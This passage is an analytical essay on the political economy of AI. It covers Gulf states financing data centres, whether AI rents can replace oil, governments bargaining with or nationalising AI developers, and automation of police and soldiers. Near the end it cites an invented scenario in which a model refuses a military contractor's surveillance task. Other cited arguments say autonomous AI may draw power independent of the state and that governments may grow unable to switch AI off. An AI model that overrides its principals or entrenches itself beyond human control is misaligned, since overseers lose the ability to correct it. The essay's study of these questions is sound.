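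Iran said the sites were legitimate targets because the American military ran AI systems on Amazon's computers. The requirement that American companies operate the new data centres may therefore make those centres more attractive targets. The war did not stop construction. Work on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea campus, which is about as far from Iran as the kingdom's territory allows, started six months after the first strikes.

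Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Many users of a damaged data centre can move to another country within days, and some won't come back, whereas refineries still need oil after an attack on an oilfield and may have to wait for repairs.

### The Gulf's advantages

Electricity is the Gulf's clearest advantage. A Saudi solar project agreed in October 2025 will sell power for 1.1 cents a kilowatt-hour, one of the lowest solar prices ever offered. Governments also build quickly. In the same month, Abu Dhabi's state energy company broke ground on a huge solar plant with batteries, due in 2027. Officials had planned to use it to make hydrogen for export, but they now intend to use most of its output for data centres.

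In the United States, local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Gulf residents seldom protest, and subsidies keep their electricity bills from rising when a data centre opens nearby. So the independence from citizens that Beblawi and Luciani described gives these governments a commercial advantage. It also makes mistakes more likely, because a few royals can commit billions to a bad project and no one can stop them.

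Gulf funds, which together manage more than $5 trillion, can also wait longer for a return than many private investors. A fund that doesn't need its money back for twenty years can build power lines before it has any customers.

### Whether computing power can replace oil

Phenomenal World reports that consultants have told Gulf governments to expect large new income from AI. Humain's chief executive wants Saudi Arabia to handle 6 to 7% of the world's AI work by 2034. To replace oil, though, computing would have to earn rent as well as revenue.

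In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain $293 million for chips that will use 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At that rate, chips for 100 megawatts would cost nearly $1.2 billion. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates that building a site of that size will cost $1 billion. If the chips last five years and the building lasts twenty, together they would cost about $285 million a year before interest.

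Suppose electricity costs 3 cents a kilowatt-hour in Saudi Arabia and 8 cents at a similar site in the United States. The Saudi site needs more electricity for cooling. By Alexander's figures, a Gulf data centre draws 1.8 megawatts for every megawatt its computers use, compared with a world average of 1.54. If each site's computers use 100 megawatts and the American site matches the world average, the Saudi site would pay about $47 million a year for power and the American one about $108 million.

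| Yearly cost of a 100-megawatt site, in millions of dollars | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and building | 285 | 285 |
| Electricity | 47 | 108 |
| Total | 332 | 393 |

If competition pushed the price of computing down to the American site's costs, the Saudi owner would keep $61 million as rent, or about 15% of revenue. The rent on the barrel of oil that cost $10 to lift and sold for $70 was 86%. Interest would reduce the 15%, and so would more expensive or shorter-lived chips. If the chips lasted only three years, the rent would be about 11%.

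Some of this rent still comes from oil and gas. Gulf power stations mostly burn domestic gas, which governments have traditionally sold to them well below market prices. When a state sells cheap gas to a power station that supplies its own data centre, it gives up income from gas to make a profit on computing.

Gulf governments would also find it hard to raise the price of computing by limiting supply, the way they raised the price of oil in the 1970s. CSIS notes that no single region can capture computing power, which depends on chips, software, energy and data centres in different places. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026. Holding back computing is also more costly than holding back oil, because oil left in the ground can be sold later, while unused computing time is lost and idle chips lose value.

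Scarce electricity could still make the Gulf's position much stronger. The same Saudi fund agreed to lend Humain $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve up to a gigawatt, forty times the capacity of the chips in the other loan. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that chips will become easier to get than grid connections. If that happens, developers might pay well above cost for a site that can open a year sooner. The state would then earn real rent from land and long-lived power lines that it owns, but only until other countries had built enough power lines of their own.

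### Rentiers without control

For now, Gulf governments are mostly investing oil rents in AI that other people control. They profit when American developers do well, but they can't replace the people who run those companies, and they need American permission to buy more chips. They are in a similar position to the oil states before the 1970s, which received a share of the profit while foreign companies made the decisions, except that today's Gulf officials can sell their shares whenever they like.

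That may be enough to keep them independent of their own citizens. Dividends from foreign AI companies would be external rent by Daoud's definition, and a ruler could live on them without any say over how the models work. Officials also do not need to own a developer to use AI against their opponents. CSIS describes camera networks in Abu Dhabi and Dubai that already use AI to recognise faces and analyse behaviour, and warns that they could restrict dissent further.

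## Whether officials with AI revenue would still need owners and developers

A government that lives on AI income needs somebody to pay for next year's chips and somebody to build next year's model. Private investors now do the first job and developers do the second, so either group could withhold something the government needs. Officials can try to do either job themselves, or they can punish refusal severely enough to deter it.

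### The structural power of capital

Officials often do what investors want without being asked. In 1977, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Governments need companies to create jobs but can't order them to invest, so they offer inducements. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland gives the example of Brandenburg, a German state whose social democratic government dealt with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory.

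Fred Block, an American sociologist, explained the same year why this requires no conspiracy in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin later reprinted. In his account, each investor considers taxes, public order and the prospects for growth when deciding whether to invest. If enough of them lose confidence, tax revenue and employment fall, and officials may lose office. Block writes that when a left-wing government such as Salvador Allende's in Chile attempts reforms, speculators typically sell the currency and prices rise. The government then imposes controls, owners stop investing, and the government gives in or falls. YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power* (2020) calls such a withdrawal of investment a capital strike.

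A capital strike, in which owners withhold investment, would reduce the revenue of a state that lived on AI taxes, but it might lose officials fewer votes than it would today. Falling investment usually hurts officials because it puts voters out of work. If AI already did most of the work and voters lived on government payments, cancelling a data centre would put few of them out of work. If the state had savings, officials could wait for investors to come back.

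Taxes also don't have to discourage investment. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) found in a formal model that almost any division of income between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment, given the right taxes. Suppose a company has made 100 million dollars and can earn 10% on whatever it reinvests. The government takes half of what the owners withdraw and doesn't tax what they leave in. Owners who withdraw everything now keep 50 million. If they reinvest the full 100 million and withdraw 110 million a year later, they keep 55 million. They still earn 10% by waiting, as they would without the tax.

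But if the owners hear that this tax will start next year, they can withdraw 100 million now or keep 55 million by waiting, so they will withdraw. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that a policy that is harmless once in force can still reduce investment while people expect it. This makes democracies more vulnerable than autocracies, since a legislature debates a tax for months while an autocrat can decree one overnight.

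In 2026 the companies showed little sign of such fears. Senator Sanders proposed in June that the government take half of every large AI company. In October the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in capital spending by nine big cloud companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The companies probably thought the bill would fail, so their spending doesn't show how they would react to one that was likely to pass.

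The orders against Anthropic did not frighten investors away either. After the June withdrawal of its best models, a cloud analyst told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. Five months later, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.6 trillion. Officials had interrupted the company's business for 19 days but had not taken any of its shareholders' property. A seizure might have had a very different effect.

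Block thought that investors' veto fails in wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a major war, the government controls the movement of capital and keeps factories busy with its own orders. Carvalho points out that Henry Ford's car factories made bombers in the Second World War, and argues that AI, unlike most industries, matters to national security in peacetime too. Officials may therefore be able to claim wartime powers over AI companies for much longer than they could over Ford.

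In a depression, investors have already stopped investing, so threatening to stop gives them little leverage. Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders propose a takeover in such circumstances in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The stock market had not rejected Anthropic by late November 2026, but a crash would make their plan much cheaper.

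### What it would cost to replace the owners

A government that took over the AI industry would have to keep spending on it. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). That spending, not all of which is for AI, equals about a seventh of US federal revenue. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research and development budget at $200 billion.

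Officials would not have to raise all this money through taxes, because they would also own the companies' income, but they would have to leave most of that income in the business. The company in the earlier example could spare only 5 billion of the 100 billion dollars it earned, because running its models cost 30 billion and developing the next one cost 65 billion. If a government owned the company and took 20 billion for pensions, the company would have only 50 billion left for the next model, and its customers would start to move to a competitor.

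Norway's government has shown this kind of restraint and Venezuela's did not, but Venezuela's oil output took years to collapse. An AI company that missed one generation of models might lose its customers within months.

Private owners also choose what to fund. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that nationalisation would end the experimentation that produces new models, and notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. A government that had taken over the industry then would probably have funded the companies it knew. But officials could avoid this by owning part of several competing companies, as Abu Dhabi does.

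### What a government could seize

Vernon's obsolescing bargain favoured oil governments because a pipeline can't leave and stays useful for decades. In an AI company, only the data centre buildings and their power connections share both traits. Officials could also stop the chips from leaving, but the most advanced ones become obsolete in two to three years. The government would then have to buy more from Nvidia, which depends on factories in Taiwan. Seizing Nvidia wouldn't give even American officials control of those factories.

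Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that people can distribute weights around the world within hours. A company could therefore get a copy out of the country before the police arrived. Officials could also copy the weights without removing the company's copy.

Either way, officials would not have the best model for long. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI developer, calls the government's victory in such a case a "depreciating asset", because competitors would have a better model within three months and hobbyists might be running one at home within a year.

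Officials would need engineers to build the next model, and those engineers can resign. California law lets them join a competitor at once, and many are already rich. Senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after leaving in a dispute over safety. Much of what engineers know about training models is not written down. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, but jhallard wrote in 2026 that it had still not caught up.

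jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The company does it, but takes twice as long as usual because nobody works late any more. Three or four senior researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors now see a political risk and offer less money, so the company can't pay for computing it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board, then adds security clearances and reports. By the time officials control the company, its models are no longer among the best.

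The story is invented, and somebody who has worked in such a company may overestimate how hard its staff are to replace. PDVSA's managers made that mistake, but the oil was still in the ground when Chávez replaced them. jhallard estimates that American AI developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026, so a year of disruption could have erased that lead.

Chinese officials behave as if they need their developers. In policy documents, they stress better pay for researchers and support for private firms. They have far more power over private companies than American officials do, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that they mostly steer AI companies through procurement, standards and access to computing. It also argues that a nationalised company that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to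 the state's computers.

How much officials need owners and developers depends on what they want AI for. A government that lives on AI revenue needs models that customers will pay for, and few will pay much for a model that is worse than one they can download for free. But older models can still do a lot to help a government recognise faces in a crowd or read its citizens' messages. Officials who seized an AI company could therefore lose their income and still gain the means to control their citizens.

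### How officials close the exits

Officials can do little to make engineers work hard, but they can make it difficult for engineers to leave companies that cooperate with the government. Many engineers at leading developers are foreigners on work visas. jhallard suggests that a government could renew visas faster for people at cooperative companies, or require security clearances and grant exemptions only to those companies. It could also give a favoured company priority for chips and electricity.

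*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a more drastic method. If a government project took all the computing power needed to train the most advanced models, no private company could train one, even though the government had not nationalised any companies. Engineers could still resign, but they could not build a leading model anywhere else in the country.

Owners sometimes help officials against developers. According to press reports cited by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business warned American officials about the weakness in Anthropic's Fable model that led to the withdrawal order. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and rents it computers. A developer in that position has to worry about the company that supplies its computers as well as its government.

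*The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that governments have always ended up controlling the military uses of technologies that shift the balance of power between states, as with nuclear weapons. They didn't necessarily own the technology. Encryption is a less encouraging precedent for officials. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition for much of the 1990s, but the software spread anyway, and by 2000 officials had dropped most of the export restrictions. AI weights are also easy to copy, though running the largest models takes chips that are much easier to control.

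Controls also change when new people take charge. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce its predecessor's rule on AI chip exports, although it kept other controls. The paper argues that states can regulate markets and restrict supplies, but private companies still decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. The withdrawal of Fable, so far brief, is an exception to companies' control over release.

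### A bargain over 100

A simple bargain shows how much these powers might be worth. Suppose a government and a developer have to divide an income of 100 billion dollars a year. Each has a fallback, which is what it would get if the talks failed. In the simplest version of a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side receives its fallback plus half of what is left after subtracting both fallbacks from the total.

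| Position of the state | State's fallback | Developer's fallback | Left to divide | State gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has other suppliers, and the developer has few places to go | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| It can run the AI itself and has blocked every exit | 80 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| It is one customer among many | 5 | 60 | 35 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

The state's share works out as

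50 + (state's fallback − developer's fallback) / 2

Officials therefore gain 5 billion either by raising their own fallback by 10 billion or by lowering the developer's by the same amount. A public AI laboratory that could replace the developer would take years to build, but officials can impose an export ban in a day. This may be why governments have been quicker to restrict AI companies than to compete with them.

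If the two fallbacks add up to more than 100, no deal would be acceptable to both sides. The Pentagon and Anthropic were probably in this position, since each could manage without the other.

The United States in 2026 looks most like the first row. Several developers compete for the government's business. One that moved abroad would lose its American electricity connections and many of its staff, and it would need the government's permission to take its best chips. Yet the federal government collects far less than 55% of AI profits. One reason is that the example divides the income of an existing business, while officials also want the owners to build the next one. Officials also worry about falling behind China, and the companies lobby them, which makes them less willing to risk a fight by using their bargaining power.

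No government is clearly in the second row. To be there, a government would need its own data centres, people or AI systems able to keep improving the models, and enough control of its borders to stop engineers from leaving. China comes closest, but its officials are reluctant to seize companies, which suggests they don't think they could keep 80% of the income without the owners and developers.

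Most countries are in the third row. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how states without leading developers depend on foreign ones, whose governments may withdraw access. Carvalho warns that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country critical applications. In June 2026, though, American officials cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models.

Open-weight models help such countries even if they seldom use them. Suppose a free model raised the state's fallback from 5 to 35 billion. The state would then get 37.5 billion instead of 22.5 billion, because the developer would know that the state could manage alone.

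### If AI can do the engineers' work

The developer's share in the first row, 45 billion dollars, is divided between its shareholders and engineers. Suppose the shareholders could make 20 billion without their current engineers, by renting the data centres to a competitor, and the engineers could earn 15 billion elsewhere. By the same rule, they split the remaining 10 billion equally, so shareholders get 25 billion and engineers get 20 billion.

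Now suppose AI can do nearly all of the engineers' work. Competitors no longer want to hire them, so their fallback drops to zero, and the shareholders could make 40 billion without them. The engineers' share falls to 2.5 billion and the shareholders' rises to 42.5 billion.

But officials don't need the engineers any more either. If they could seize the company and run it with its own AI, and they blocked its exits, the bargain would move to the second row, where the whole company gets 10 billion. Even if the shareholders kept all of it, they would have less than half of the 25 billion they received when they shared with the engineers. When the engineers were hard to replace, they were expensive, but they also protected the shareholders from the state.

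jhallard makes a similar point about managers. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks when a government squeezes it, but one that 15 executives run with automated research is more like an arms manufacturer. Governments have long experience of handling executives, whom they can replace or threaten with prosecution. So officials might do best to wait until AI has replaced most of the researchers, and only then take control.

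Waiting has risks for officials too. The last 50 researchers might be the ones nobody can replace, and they could then ask for almost anything. If AI could do research unaided, it could also do it for competitors and foreign governments, and the income of 100 billion might disappear. Officials might soon find out whether AI can do research unaided. The Cairo Review cites a June 2026 Anthropic essay arguing that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help.

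### Police, soldiers and clerks

Rulers need people to carry out orders as well as people who bring in money. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that they can also stand aside while others overthrow the government. They have families and neighbours, so a government that treats the population very badly risks losing their loyalty. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying voluntarily.

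AI could remove these limits. Drones sent against a crowd would have no relatives in it. Software that detected tax evasion would make officials less dependent on people's willingness to pay. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems, if officials could control them, would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Such systems would have solved problems for the Saudi rulers, whose clerks overlooked offences by their own cousins and whose princes commanded their own troops.

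In Venezuela's 2002 coup attempt, both sides needed soldiers who would follow them. With automated forces, the outcome of a coup might depend instead on who could change the software.

Fewer people would then be able to bring down a ruler, but their loyalty might be very expensive. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's earlier example, a ruler with a billion dollars a year kept 1,000 supporters loyal for about 100 million in total, because a million people could replace them. Suppose the ruler instead depends on 12 engineers who maintain the security systems, and only 15 people in the country can do the job. A rival who took power would probably need the same engineers, so each has a four-in-five chance of keeping the job after a coup. By the same formula, their loyalty costs about 357 million dollars a year, or 30 million each. If 10,000 people could do the work, the same loyalty would cost about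 100 million. Replacing soldiers with AI therefore makes a ruler more secure only if the people who maintain the AI are easy to replace.

### Depending on the supplier, or on the AI

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace an AI supplier. After the government had labelled Anthropic a threat, the American military was still using Claude on its classified systems during a war with Iran, according to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune reported that by mid-June, about four months after the dispute became public, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer rely on one provider. Yet The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, to help with cyber operations.

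Four months is a long time in a war, though not for a ministry. A ruler with only one supplier could not switch at all and would have to accept its conditions, some of which might be built into the model. In jhallard's invented dispute, the military gets a contract without restrictions, but the model still refuses to sort intercepted emails because they might come from domestic surveillance.

A government can reduce this dependence by keeping copies of the weights on its own computers and buying from several suppliers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public AI infrastructure, so that states and citizens have systems of their own. But officials might still depend on the AI itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Officials who wanted to check this advice might have to ask another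 AI.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI doesn't get its power from law or the state at all, and that the state may end up as just one of its customers. Anthropic obeyed the withdrawal order, which counts against this claim, at least for now.

Officials could give that order because the government did not need the withdrawn models to function. If AI systems collected the taxes, paid the pensions and guarded the borders, switching them off would stop that work. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes that the powers of AI systems should expire unless the authorities renew them, like emergency powers. A government could refuse renewal only if it still had enough trained clerks and soldiers to take over. Keeping those people would be expensive, and a ruler who had adopted AI to get rid of them would have little reason to pay for it.
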